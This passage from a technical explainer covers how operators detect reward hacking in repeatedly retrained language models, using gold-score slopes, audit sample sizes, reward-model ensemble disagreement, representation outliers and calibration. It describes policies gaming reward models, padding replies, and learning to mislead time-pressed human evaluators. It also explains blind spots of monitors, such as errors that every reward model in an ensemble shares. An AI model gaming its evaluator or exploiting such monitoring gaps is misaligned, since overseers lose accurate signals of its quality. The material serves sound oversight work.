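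In practice an operator would replace the slope with the gold score gained per unit of proxy score. The proxy score eventually rises roughly in line with d, so this ratio and the slope decline together. The ratio also avoids relying on KL, which varies widely between training methods for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead of against KL, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling looked much more alike.

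A halved slope is better treated as a reason to audit more outputs than as proof of exploitation. Under this formula every run reaches that point, including runs that stop long before the peak, so an alarm set there would go off in healthy training. When the slope halves also depends on the starting point, which can't be d = 0 because the formula gives an infinite slope there, and Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds at that point. In the example, the slope halves at a KL of about 5 if measured from d = 0.5 instead of d = 1.

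Predicting the peak by fitting the formula to early checkpoints is fragile because the peak, at d = exp(a/b − 1), is sensitive to small errors in b. If the operator estimates b as 0.27 when it is really 0.30, the predicted peak is 223 nats instead of 106. Measuring the slope as training proceeds is safer.

### How well the formula has held up

Later work supports the general shape more strongly than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgments as the gold reference. The reinforcement learning formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula.

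A quadratic in d has the same form as the best-of-n formula, so the data were not enough to distinguish the two formulas. Both give an early warning, but the quadratic gives a shorter one. Under the quadratic, the slope falls to half its initial value when d is halfway to the peak, which is at a quarter of the peak's KL. In the invented run, the slope halved at about a tenth of the peak's KL.

The original formula also left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit from a simplified model in which the qualities of possible replies are independent draws from a bell curve. The gain in gold cannot exceed

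σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of quality, K is the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy, M is the number of preference comparisons, and p is the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, the limit grows with the square root of K, which matches the early rise that Gao and colleagues observed. Once the preference data set the limit, moving the policy further cannot raise it and gives the policy more room to exploit the reward model.

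To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied M from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold gain closely followed the square root of ln M. With the smallest proxy, this explained 99.2% of the variation, but ln M itself explained 99.0%, so the exact form is again uncertain there. Growth in proportion to √M explained only 80.3%.

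The result suggests that collecting more ratings does little to delay exploitation, since going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of ln M by only about a quarter. However, the evidence comes from best-of-n sampling and from mathematically reweighting a fixed pool of replies, and a model supplied the gold labels. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and actual policy training as the next things to test.

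### What repeated rounds add

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh preferences and refitting the reward model between rounds. If the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each round contributes (d/k)(a − b ln(d/k)), and the total is

gold = d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

In the invented run, covering the same distance in four rounds instead of one would raise the final gold score from 3.1 to 7.4. This estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues warned that this kind of estimate must fail if there are too many rounds and each is too short.

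The four-round simulation by Wolf and colleagues tests this estimate. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. Each round collected preferences on 1,000 prompts and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, the proxy and gold models scored the policy's replies to 2,000 prompts it had not trained on. The team ran each setting with eight random seeds, except one that used four.

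In the runs that pooled all the preference data and restarted the policy each time, the mean gap kept narrowing, but by less in later rounds. Pooling helped most between about 50 and 200 nats, where it produced better gold scores than using only the newest data or an equal sample from each round.

In the same runs, MMD fell at first, as the policy's outputs came to resemble those in the reward model's training data. As the policy moved further, the two distributions separated again in every round, most rapidly in the first. An operator watching only the mean gap across rounds would have missed this. However, a low MMD did not guarantee the best policy. With only the newest data, MMD stayed low throughout the final round, yet gold scores were worse than with pooled data.

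The estimate for repeated rounds assumes that each round continues from the last, which is the setup in which the policies failed to recover. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's choices had become so predictable that it rarely tried anything new. This suggests that a and b change once a policy has over-optimised. It doesn't cleanly refute the estimate, because they trained each round well past the peak, and a careful operator would try to stop before it.

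They also tried a compromise, starting each round from a blend of the previous round's initial and final weights. On average, these policies improved from round to round, more so with the larger reward model, but the runs that had over-optimised badly still did not recover. An operator has only one production model, and a good average over eight runs doesn't rule out that model being one of the bad ones. The slope of the operator's own run is more informative, if someone measures it before the peak.

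### A collapse with two dates

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes training a small search agent, a model with 4 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The gold reference was a simple check of whether the answer was correct. The reward added points for overlap with the correct answer and for using retrieved text, and subtracted points for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. Each part counted whether or not the answer was right, so the model could raise its reward by looking diligent.

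At step 500, an average of about 26.8% of the model's answers to held-out questions exactly matched the correct ones. By step 1,000, this fell to about 19.9%, while the training score rose to about 0.50 and the measure of how well answers used retrieved text was 88%. At step 1,302, the training score also collapsed, and outputs began hitting the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416, so length was not the underlying cause.

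These dates come from the book's table and conflict with the surrounding text, which says that reward and accuracy separated at step 1,302, with the reward still climbing. The table is more plausible because it gives measurements from before that step. If the table is right, the separation began by step 1,000 and the failure became obvious in the training score at step 1,302, so the correctness check revealed the problem at least 300 steps before the training score did.

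This came before the collapse but after the loss of quality. The measurements were 500 steps apart, so they don't show when the decline started. Verma reports no intermediate measurement in that table from which to calculate a slope.

A fall of 6.9 points could be due to chance if the test has too few questions. Verma tested the agent on six sets of questions, at first with about 36 from each. With that many questions, the difference between two checkpoints has a 95% margin of error of about eight points, which is larger than the fall. With 500 questions from each set, the margin is about two points, and the fall would be well outside it.

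### How many labels a reading needs

The number of labels depends mainly on how small a change the operator wants to catch. Suppose the correlation between proxy and gold is 0.84 in a healthy system, and the operator wants to know if it has dropped to 0.69. Correlations near 1 vary less from sample to sample than those near 0, so the standard calculation first converts each correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

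This gives 1.22 for 0.84 and 0.85 for 0.69. To compare two checkpoints with n labels each, the operator needs

n = 3 + 2 × ((2.33 + 1.28)/(1.22 − 0.85))²

With unrounded values, the answer is about 190 labels per checkpoint. The 2.33 limits false alarms to 1% of comparisons in which nothing has changed, or about one every two years for a weekly loop. The 1.28 gives a 90% chance of catching a real drop of this size.

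The weekly assistant's 200 audits are just enough if all are drawn at random and the auditors give graded marks. Pass-or-fail marks carry less information, so they would need a larger sample. If the operator has already measured the healthy correlation on thousands of outputs, so that its error is negligible, about 100 new labels are enough. Detecting a smaller drop, from 0.84 to 0.79, takes about 1,160 labels per checkpoint.

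Frequent releases make auditing more expensive. At Cursor's fastest pace, one release every five hours, 190 labels per checkpoint would require about 900 careful audits a day. An operator could combine several checkpoints in one sample but would then notice changes later. The simulations avoided this constraint because they used models as their gold references. Wolf and colleagues needed 40,000 gold scores for each round of a single run, which few companies would buy from human auditors.

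The slope takes the most labels to measure reliably because it compares one change with another. In the invented run, the gold score rises by 0.58 between d = 1 and d = 2, and by 0.33 between d = 3 and d = 4. If gold grades have a standard deviation of one, distinguishing these two gains with the same error rates takes nearly 800 labels at each of the four checkpoints. This offsets much of the slope's theoretical advantage. With 200 labels, the operator could see a suspicious trend but not raise a reliable alarm from it. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint reduces the number of labels somewhat, because differences in difficulty between prompts then cancel out.

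Inconsistent auditors also limit how high the correlation can be. If two auditors' grades for the same outputs correlate at 0.7, even a perfect evaluator's scores would correlate at only about 0.84 with one auditor's grades. Averaging two auditors' grades raises this limit to about 0.91. A fall in the correlation could therefore mean that the auditors are tired or that new ones have joined, so operators should have two people grade some of the outputs in every round.

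### When the gold reference is wrong

All of these calculations treat the gold reference as the truth. In the simulations this is correct by definition, because quality is defined as a larger model's score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this setup omits a second kind of over-optimisation, in which labellers prefer outputs that only appear to do what they want. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

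*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported that training on human feedback made a model better at convincing evaluators with limited time that its answers were right, without making the answers more accurate. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking is a later example of the same difficulty. An auditor who saw only the final reply could not have known that no search had taken place, so auditors of models that use tools need the tool logs as well as the text.

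The damage is worst when the gold reference shares the evaluator's bias. In the earlier example, the assistant's quality fell by 0.1 while its evaluator's bias grew by 0.9, so its score rose by 0.8. If the auditors share two-thirds of that extra bias, their grades rise by 0.5. The gap between the score and the audits then grows by only 0.3, and the audits appear to confirm that the assistant has improved.

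Auditors are likely to share the evaluator's mistakes when they resemble the people whose ratings trained the reward model and work under the same time pressure. A larger AI judge may not solve this. Gao and colleagues caution that different reward models may be substantially correlated, which is one reason their synthetic results might not carry over to human judgments. A gold model trained on similar data could therefore repeat the proxy's mistakes.

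Correctness checks such as hidden tests give the same result however confident or persuasive an answer sounds. But they cover only the parts of a task that someone has turned into tests. Code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain, and no test can determine whether advice to a grieving user was kind.

The checks can also be faulty. In one of Verma's mathematics evaluations, the scoring script cut off the model's reasoning after 512 tokens and then searched loosely for an answer, which made a working model look broken. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and stricter answer extraction, the model scored 90.5%. In the search project, two evaluations of the same version, each with 500 questions per set, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma has not established why, but suggests several possible causes, including differences in the questions, the answer extraction or the description of the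 search tool. This 7.7-point difference is larger than the drop that accompanied the reward hacking. An unnoticed change in the scoring script could therefore be mistaken for exploitation, or hide it.

Delayed outcomes also provide evidence that is hard to distort with persuasive writing. An operator can check whether code is still in use a month later, or whether a user returned with the same problem. These outcomes arrive too late to be an early warning, since a model retrained weekly will have gone through four more versions before a 30-day outcome is known. They can also mislead. For example, a coding model could increase the share of its code that stays in use by attempting only easy edits.

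Outputs that later failed are better used to check the auditors. Each month the operator can calculate what share of them the auditors had approved. If that share is rising, the policy may be learning to satisfy the auditors too, and the recent gold grades deserve less trust. A change in the auditors' standards could produce the same rise. To tell the two apart, the operator can include a fixed set of old outputs in each round's audit without telling the auditors. If the auditors grade those outputs differently over time, their standards have changed.

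## Checking how sure the reward model is about the current model's outputs

Careful audits are slow and expensive, but measuring a reward model's confidence takes only computing time. An operator who has the budget for 200 audits a week could easily have a reward model score 100,000 outputs.

The reward model's confidence might fall before output quality does, because the policy drifts towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, so it has to extrapolate to score them. Suppose the training comparisons contain replies of 50 to 300 words, and people slightly preferred the longer ones. That data doesn't determine how to score a reply of 1,000 words. One reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer replies while another stops doing so, even though both are equally accurate on replies within the original range.

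Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Helping or Herding?* by training 25 reward models for each task and model size. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times. On familiar comparisons of summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 outputs, they gave their highest scores to different outputs more than half the time. The problem persists beyond those small models. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that many reward models for reasoning tasks remain unreliable on unfamiliar subjects, difficulty levels and formats.

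### Four measures of confidence

The simplest measure needs only one reward model. The standard Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability that people will prefer reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

A score difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. This probability is a poor warning signal. If the operator compares the current policy's replies with the starting policy's, it rises simply because training raises scores. If both replies come from the current policy, it moves towards 50% whenever the replies become more alike. Neither change shows that the reward model is extrapolating.

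Ensemble disagreement is the spread, usually the standard deviation, of the scores that several separately trained reward models give the same output. These scores have no fixed zero point, and the zero can differ from one prompt to the next, so two reward models can agree about every comparison and still give very different scores. Subtracting each model's score for a fixed reference reply to the same prompt removes this false disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with it during training by adding a small penalty that kept the two scores in each pair centred near zero.

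Dropout can estimate spread with less compute. It randomly switches off some of a network's internal units, and developers normally use it only in training. If the operator leaves it on and scores the same reply 20 times, the standard deviation of the scores shows how much the result depends on particular units. However, all 20 scores come from one set of weights, so they can't show what a reward model with different pretraining would have learned.

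The last measure ignores the scores and looks at how unusual the reply is. Before scoring a reply, a reward model converts it into a list of numbers, its internal representation. The operator collects these representations for familiar replies, such as those in the reward model's training data, and calculates their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The Mahalanobis distance of a new reply with representation s is

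D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a reply is from the mean of familiar replies, relative to how much those replies vary in each direction. For example, with two independent directions, familiar replies might have a standard deviation of 2 in the first and 0.25 in the second. A reply 4 units from the mean in the first direction has a distance of 2, which is unremarkable, while a reply only 1 unit away in the second has a distance of 4, which is very unusual. But an unusual reply can also be unusually good, and new kinds of user request raise the distance too. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint rules out new requests as the cause, but the distance can still rise because the replies have improved.

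### When all five reward models are wrong

In the following invented example, five reward models score three replies. Each score is relative to a plain reply to the same prompt, so zero means the reply scored the same as the plain one.

| Reply | Five scores | Average | Spread | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | 2.1, −0.6, 0.2, −0.9, −0.3 | 0.1 | 1.06 | −0.5 |
| Padded with a needless list | 1.6, 1.8, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.14 | −0.5 |
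| Good | 0.9, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 1.0 |

The first reward model alone would have strongly rewarded the off-topic reply. The other four lower the average, and the wide spread in scores marks the reply as suspicious. The padded reply is just as bad, but all five models overrate it. Its spread is the same as the good reply's, and its average is higher. The average scores imply, by the Bradley–Terry formula, an 85% chance that people will prefer the padded reply to the plain one, but the true figure is 38%.

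Training on the average score also favours errors that all five models share. If one model overrates a reply, the average rises by only a fifth of that model's error, but if all five overrate it by the same amount, the average rises by the full amount. The policy is therefore likely to exploit errors that don't show up as disagreement between the models.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make the point exact. They divide each model's error into a part c that all the models share and a part u of its own. If these parts are independent and there are J models, then

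- variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J
- expected disagreement, as a variance = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

The shared error c does not appear in the second formula, and Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores can recover it. If every model overrates a reply by 2 points, the scores are the same as if the reply were 2 points better and the models scored it correctly. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a gold reference.

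Another AI judge may not provide that evidence. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families and found that the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one judge must therefore have measured the quality of the open-ended replies poorly.

Enlarging the ensemble doesn't help much either. If the models' errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging J models reduces error as much as averaging J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones would. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more can never bring the total above two. In Afrin and Shihab's audit of existing reward models, four were equivalent to about 1.5.

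### How disagreement changed during training

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) were the first to use ensembles against over-optimisation in language models, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed for the final layer and the order of the examples. The gold reference was a reward model with 7 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. In half of the experiments they reversed 25% of the preference labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

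When the policy trained on the average of five 44-million-parameter reward models, the variance of their scores nearly tripled. With the noisy labels, the variance started much higher and grew about 2.5 times. These overall increases don't show whether disagreement rose before the gold score peaked. Because the starting points differed, an alarm level from one system may not suit another, so each operator needs a baseline. The size of the increase also depends on the statistic used, since tripling the variance raises the standard deviation by only 73%.

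Every 2,000 training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries for each prompt and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, particularly when the KL penalty was weak. It was substantially lower between models with different pretraining than between models that differed only in fine-tuning. An ensemble like the one Coste and colleagues used, whose members all start from the same pretrained model, therefore tends to understate the uncertainty.

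Pretraining each reward model in an ensemble separately is expensive, so developers usually have the members share weights instead. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share one network and differ only in their final layers, or in small sets of added weights called LoRA adapters. These ensembles take less compute to run, but the more their members share, the more likely they are to make the same errors.

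Even the ensembles of differently pretrained reward models missed some conspicuous exploits. In the assistant data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies contained lists, so people had shown no preference for them. Yet policies trained on the ensemble, or on any three of its five members, used lists in about half of their replies. Training on another ensemble doubled the length of summaries. A third ensemble was meant to reward factual accuracy, but its policy learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong.

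Eisenstein and colleagues suggest an explanation. Ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but tend to underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong way. The researchers expect dropout to have the same weakness. If they are right, disagreement could rise as the policy moves away from the training data and fall again once it settles on an error that all the models share, so a return to normal would not show that the policy has stopped exploiting the reward model.

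More recent work has found the same limit with other evaluators. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the combined judgments of several evaluators first became more accurate at school mathematics, but with further training its accuracy fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The same happened with a single evaluator. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if an ensemble's members share a bias, training converges on the policy favoured by that bias.

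### Outliers in the reward model's representation

Distance can catch some replies that fool every member of an ensemble, because a reply can be unusual even when all the scores agree. The main evidence comes from *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a reward model that compresses each reply through an information bottleneck. The training objective favours information that predicts people's preferences and penalises the rest. In the resulting compact representation, exploitative replies tend to lie far from the starting model's replies.

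InfoRM's first warning signal, the cluster separation index, groups the current policy's replies into clusters. It multiplies the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest reply from the starting model by the number of replies in the cluster, then adds up the results. In one run, an ordinary reward model supplied the reward and InfoRM served only as a monitor. The index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. An operator could also use InfoRM as a monitor without replacing the production reward model. Index values are comparable only if the sample size stays fixed, because doubling the number of replies would roughly double the index.

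Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the index with one that is easier to interpret. They measure each reply's Mahalanobis distance from the starting model's replies and calculate how likely a distance that large would be if nothing had changed. The new index is the share of replies for which this probability is below 1%, and the operator can compute it without collecting any labels. With 2,000 replies and an unchanged policy, about 20 should fall below 1% by chance. If 40 do, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

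This is one of the few recent tests of reward-model uncertainty as a warning sign. Across four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. A check with GPT-4 confirmed that most of the outliers were overly cautious, irrelevant or repetitive replies. The choice of distance measure mattered, because exploitative and normal replies overlapped heavily under ordinary straight-line distance, and cosine distance barely separated them.

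The result is better evidence of detection than of early warning. Miao and colleagues report that the rise coincided with the appearance of outliers, but this is nearly true by definition because the signal counts outliers. A useful warning would also have to come before the decline in quality that GPT-4's evaluations showed later in some of the same runs. In the 2024 paper, Miao and colleagues acknowledged that their monitor had some latency. GPT-4 also checked for known patterns, so it could have classified an unfamiliar exploit as normal.

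The method also depends on InfoRM. In an ordinary reward model's representation, the outliers were more scattered and did not reliably indicate exploitation, so an operator who calculates Mahalanobis distances in an existing reward model can't assume they will be as reliable.

### Why a penalty weakens the warning

Most researchers use uncertainty to change the reward rather than to raise an alarm. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward wherever the reward model is uncertain or human preferences are ambiguous. Miao and colleagues subtract a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from the reward. Coste and colleagues tried subtracting the ensemble's variance and, separately, using only the lowest of the five scores.

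These penalties can help considerably. When Coste and colleagues used their ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 replies, both conservative methods prevented over-optimisation. In reinforcement learning, both methods reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

But penalising disagreement trains the policy to avoid disagreement, not necessarily errors. With noisy labels, variance rose by about 20% with the penalty and grew 2.5-fold without it. In reinforcement learning, some over-optimisation remained unless a KL penalty was also used, so steady variance is weaker evidence against over-optimisation in a run that penalises it. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that a monitor which feeds back into training comes under the same optimisation pressure as the reward. To use disagreement as both a penalty and a warning sign, an operator could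 penalise it in one ensemble and monitor it in a second that plays no part in training the policy, preferably one with different pretraining.

### Why refitting restores confidence

All of these experiments kept the reward model fixed while the policy trained. Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would help as much if developers periodically retrained the reward models on fresh data. Repeated retraining includes these reward model updates, which create a problem for every measure described here.

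Refitting adds the policy's latest outputs to the reward model's training data, so those outputs are no longer unfamiliar to it. The members of an ensemble all learn from the same new labels, so they will tend to agree about these outputs. If the operator also recalculates the mean and covariance from the new data, the distances shrink. This happens whether the new labels are right or wrong. Meta's reward model agreed with annotators much more often after its refit, but agreement would have risen in the same way if the annotators had shared a mistaken preference.

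The invented weekly assistant can illustrate the two possibilities. During one round it learns to open its replies by praising the user's question. The old reward models disagree about this habit because it used to be rare. The operator then refits the reward models to the latest thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

| | Old reward models | Refitted: users disliked the praise | Refitted: users liked the praise |
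|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of new replies with praise | 1.2 | −0.3 | 1.6 |
| Spread on those replies | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average score of old replies with praise | 0.4 | −0.4 | 1.3 |

The spread falls from 0.9 to 0.2 in both cases, so the refitted models' confidence alone doesn't show whether the ratings corrected the error or reinforced it. The change in scores distinguishes the two cases. In the last column, the models became more confident and also gave higher scores.

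To make this comparison, the operator has to keep the old reward models and record their scores and spread on the new outputs before refitting. The refitted models then score the same outputs. Both sets of models should also score a fixed collection of old outputs, where any change in scores must come from the evaluator because the outputs are the same. The collection should include exploits from earlier rounds, because a refitted model may start rewarding a trick that a previous one had learned to reject.

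The scores need a common scale. Subtracting the score of a plain reference reply gives them the same zero point, and dividing by each model's standard deviation on the fixed collection corrects for a refit that has stretched or compressed the scores. Because refitting also changes the representation itself, the operator should compute Mahalanobis distances for the new outputs in the old model's representation, using the old mean and covariance.

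Auditors can then use the log to choose some of the outputs they audit. The most suspicious outputs are those on which the old models disagreed, the new models agree, and the score has not fallen. These may be real improvements that the old models could not score reliably, so the auditors should grade them without seeing the scores. If the auditors grade them poorly, the new labels have probably trained the reward model to be confident about an exploit.

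The operator should also keep a reward model from the first round. If outputs drift gradually, then by the tenth round the previous round's reward model will already have been trained on most of the drift. The first-round model's scores will also differ from the current one's for harmless reasons, such as new topics, so they are better for showing how much has changed than for judging quality.

Even a complete log can't reveal an error that the old and new reward models share. Together they form a larger ensemble, and Afrin and Shihab's proof applies to it as well. If all five old models had already rewarded the praise, the spread of their scores would have been low from the start, and only the random audits could have found the problem.

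## Checking whether confidence still matches accuracy

Checking calibration means comparing the reward models' confidence with trusted judgments. Unlike ensemble disagreement, this can reveal errors that all the models share, but it requires more audits.

Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, can be measured for both the evaluator and the model being retrained. For evaluator calibration, when the reward model or AI judge gives replies an 80% chance of being preferred, auditors should prefer them about 80% of the time. For policy calibration, about 80% of the retrained model's answers should be right when it is 80% confident in them. That confidence may be a number the model states, the probability it assigns to its answer, or how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly.

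The policy's calibration and the evaluator's calibration can fail independently. A policy can become overconfident even when a test suite grades its answers correctly, and a reward model can overrate a policy whose confidence matches its accuracy. Evaluator calibration is more closely linked to exploitation, because a policy that exploits its evaluator earns higher scores than auditors would give it.

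### What the average error hides

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts comparisons into bands by the evaluator's confidence, finds the error in each band, and averages the errors according to how many comparisons each band holds:

ECE = Σ (band's share of comparisons) × |average confidence − accuracy|

In this invented example, the reward model's errors stay the same, but training moves the policy's replies into the highest band.

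| Confidence | Average confidence | Auditors agree | Error | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 60% | 59% | 1 point | 50% | 10% |
| 70–90% | 80% | 78% | 2 points | 40% | 30% |
| Above 90% | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 10% | 60% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 2.8 points before training (0.5 + 0.8 + 1.5), which looks excellent, and 9.7 points after. An operator who keeps measuring ECE on the original comparisons will still get 2.8, because most of those comparisons still fall in the lower bands.

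The ECE also ignores the direction of each error, so it counts excessive caution the same as overconfidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that it can fall just because accuracy has risen. A policy that is always 98% confident has an ECE of 38 points when it is right 60% of the time and 28 points when it is right 70% of the time, though its confidence is no more informative. They therefore also report a positive calibration error, which includes only the bands where confidence exceeds accuracy.

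An evaluator can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without being useful. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) note in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* that an evaluator which gives every answer the same probability, equal to the overall success rate, has an ECE of zero. Small samples also inflate ECE. If an operator spreads 200 audits evenly over ten confidence bands between 50% and 100%, even a perfectly calibrated evaluator will show an ECE of about 7 percentage points by chance.

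### Following the top band

Tracking predictions above 90% separately is more informative. In each round, the operator pairs the current policy's replies to a fixed set of prompts with an old version's replies, and the reward model calculates the probability that people will prefer each new reply. The operator can measure the share of pairs above 90% without labels. Auditors then judge a random sample of those pairs without knowing which reply is new or what the reward model predicted. The error is the sample's average predicted probability minus the current policy's win rate, with ties counting as half a win.

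Raw scores may need converting first. *WildReward* (2026) describes fitting two constants, a and b, so that

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score difference + b))

Constants fitted on half of a benchmark's comparisons gave an expected calibration error (ECE) below 3% on the other half. In a retraining loop, the operator should fit the constants once on past audits and then freeze them, because refitting them every round would remove the drift the measurement is meant to detect.

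*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) warns against measuring calibration on ordinary preference data using the probability that the reward model gave to the reply people preferred. People preferred every reply counted this way, so every confidence band would appear to be 100% accurate. The operator should instead use the probability of the reply the reward model scored higher, and check how often people preferred that reply.

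Checking the top confidence band takes fewer audits than most of the measurements described so far. If the reward model predicts a 95% win rate and the true rate is 80%, then 60 audited comparisons will reveal the difference about 93% of the time, with false alarms in about 1% of healthy rounds. But the operator has to sample from the band deliberately, because in the invented example, 200 audits drawn at random before training would include only about 20 from it.

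This concentration also makes rare exploits easier to detect. Suppose that 2% of replies contain an exploit, all of them are in the top band, and each has a 45% chance of winning instead of the predicted 95%. The average error across all replies is one percentage point, which is too small for 200 random audits to detect. If the top band holds a tenth of the replies, a fifth of the replies in that band contain the exploit and the band's average error is ten percentage points. Sixty audits of the top band would detect that error about 70% of the time.

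Scores higher than any in past audits have no calibration record, so the operator should count them separately. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the general point that over-optimisation is hard to detect without labelled data from the regions the policy is exploring.

*CHARM* (2025) corrects reward models that overrate the replies of particular language models, compared with those models' win rates in a public ranking by human voters. It adds a constant to the overrated model's scores so that the predicted win rate matches the human one. An operator could also track the error by calculating this constant in every round. For example, if the reward model predicts an 80% win rate from a uniform score difference of 1.39, and auditors find 70%, the difference should have been 0.85 and the correction is −0.54. A correction that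 becomes more negative from round to round would show that the reward model increasingly overrates the policy.

### How evaluators behave at high scores

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that reward models trained on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated on similar data, but were less accurate at picking the better of two replies when both had high scores. Bai and colleagues interpreted this as a loss of calibration, but they also listed less worrying possible reasons. Good replies are harder to tell apart and rarer in the training data, and their scores are closer together. Closer scores would lower accuracy even for a perfectly calibrated model.

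Their other experiment is more convincing. They split the preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against only one of the two. The models' scores agreed early in training but later diverged, with the unused model scoring the policies lower. This shows that the policies had exploited errors specific to the reward model they were trained against, though the experiment can't detect exploitation of errors that both models shared.

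*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compares a reward model's predicted preferences with an outside judge's. Fu, Zhao and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter policy with several versions of the reward. They calculated the reward model's probability that the policy's reply was better than the starting model's, and had DeepSeek-V3 judge how often it was. The two figures agreed until the predicted probability reached about 0.8, after which the relationship weakened. In the run that used the unmodified reward, the policy ended up beating its starting model in fewer than 1% of comparisons on a separate benchmark.

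Past audits are a better guide to where predictions fail in a particular system than a predicted win rate of 0.8, a figure that comes from one small policy and an AI judge. An operator might still treat 0.8 as a signal to start auditing more, since checking it takes no extra work.

Scores on public benchmarks don't settle whether an evaluator's confidence still matches its accuracy after retraining, because they are measured on fixed sets of replies, which training has not pushed towards the evaluator's errors. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports expected calibration errors on one benchmark ranging from 26.7% for a baseline reward model to 5.2% for the best of its own. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that reward models with higher leaderboard scores tended to be better calibrated, but the relationship was imperfect.

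Agnihotri and Kapoor measured an AI judge's calibration on the policy's own answers throughout training, which is much rarer. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems for 100 steps, using a 27-billion-parameter judge's estimate of the probability that each answer was correct as the reward. They had calibrated the judge on 1,024 answers from four other models and then frozen it. Across all 25,600 training answers, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 7.4 points, compared with 14.1 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The calibrated judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout the run.

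The policy really did improve, so this run shows that evaluator calibration can be slightly off but steady in healthy training. It can't show whether calibration would have warned of exploitation, because there was none. Agnihotri and Kapoor also developed the judge they were testing, and ran each experiment only once.

Their tests on fixed answers show why accuracy in the top confidence band should be broken down by task. Before any correction, answers that the judge scored above 0.9 were right 87% of the time in mathematics and 94% on a broad set of academic questions, but only 74% in coding. A judge that reads code without running it can easily miss an edge case. A policy trained on all these tasks together could exploit the judge in coding while the combined accuracy still looked acceptable.

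### Overconfidence in the policy

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) is the usual reference for how post-training affects a model's confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarises evidence that base models, which have had no post-training, are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that training on human feedback makes their calibration worse even when it makes them more accurate.

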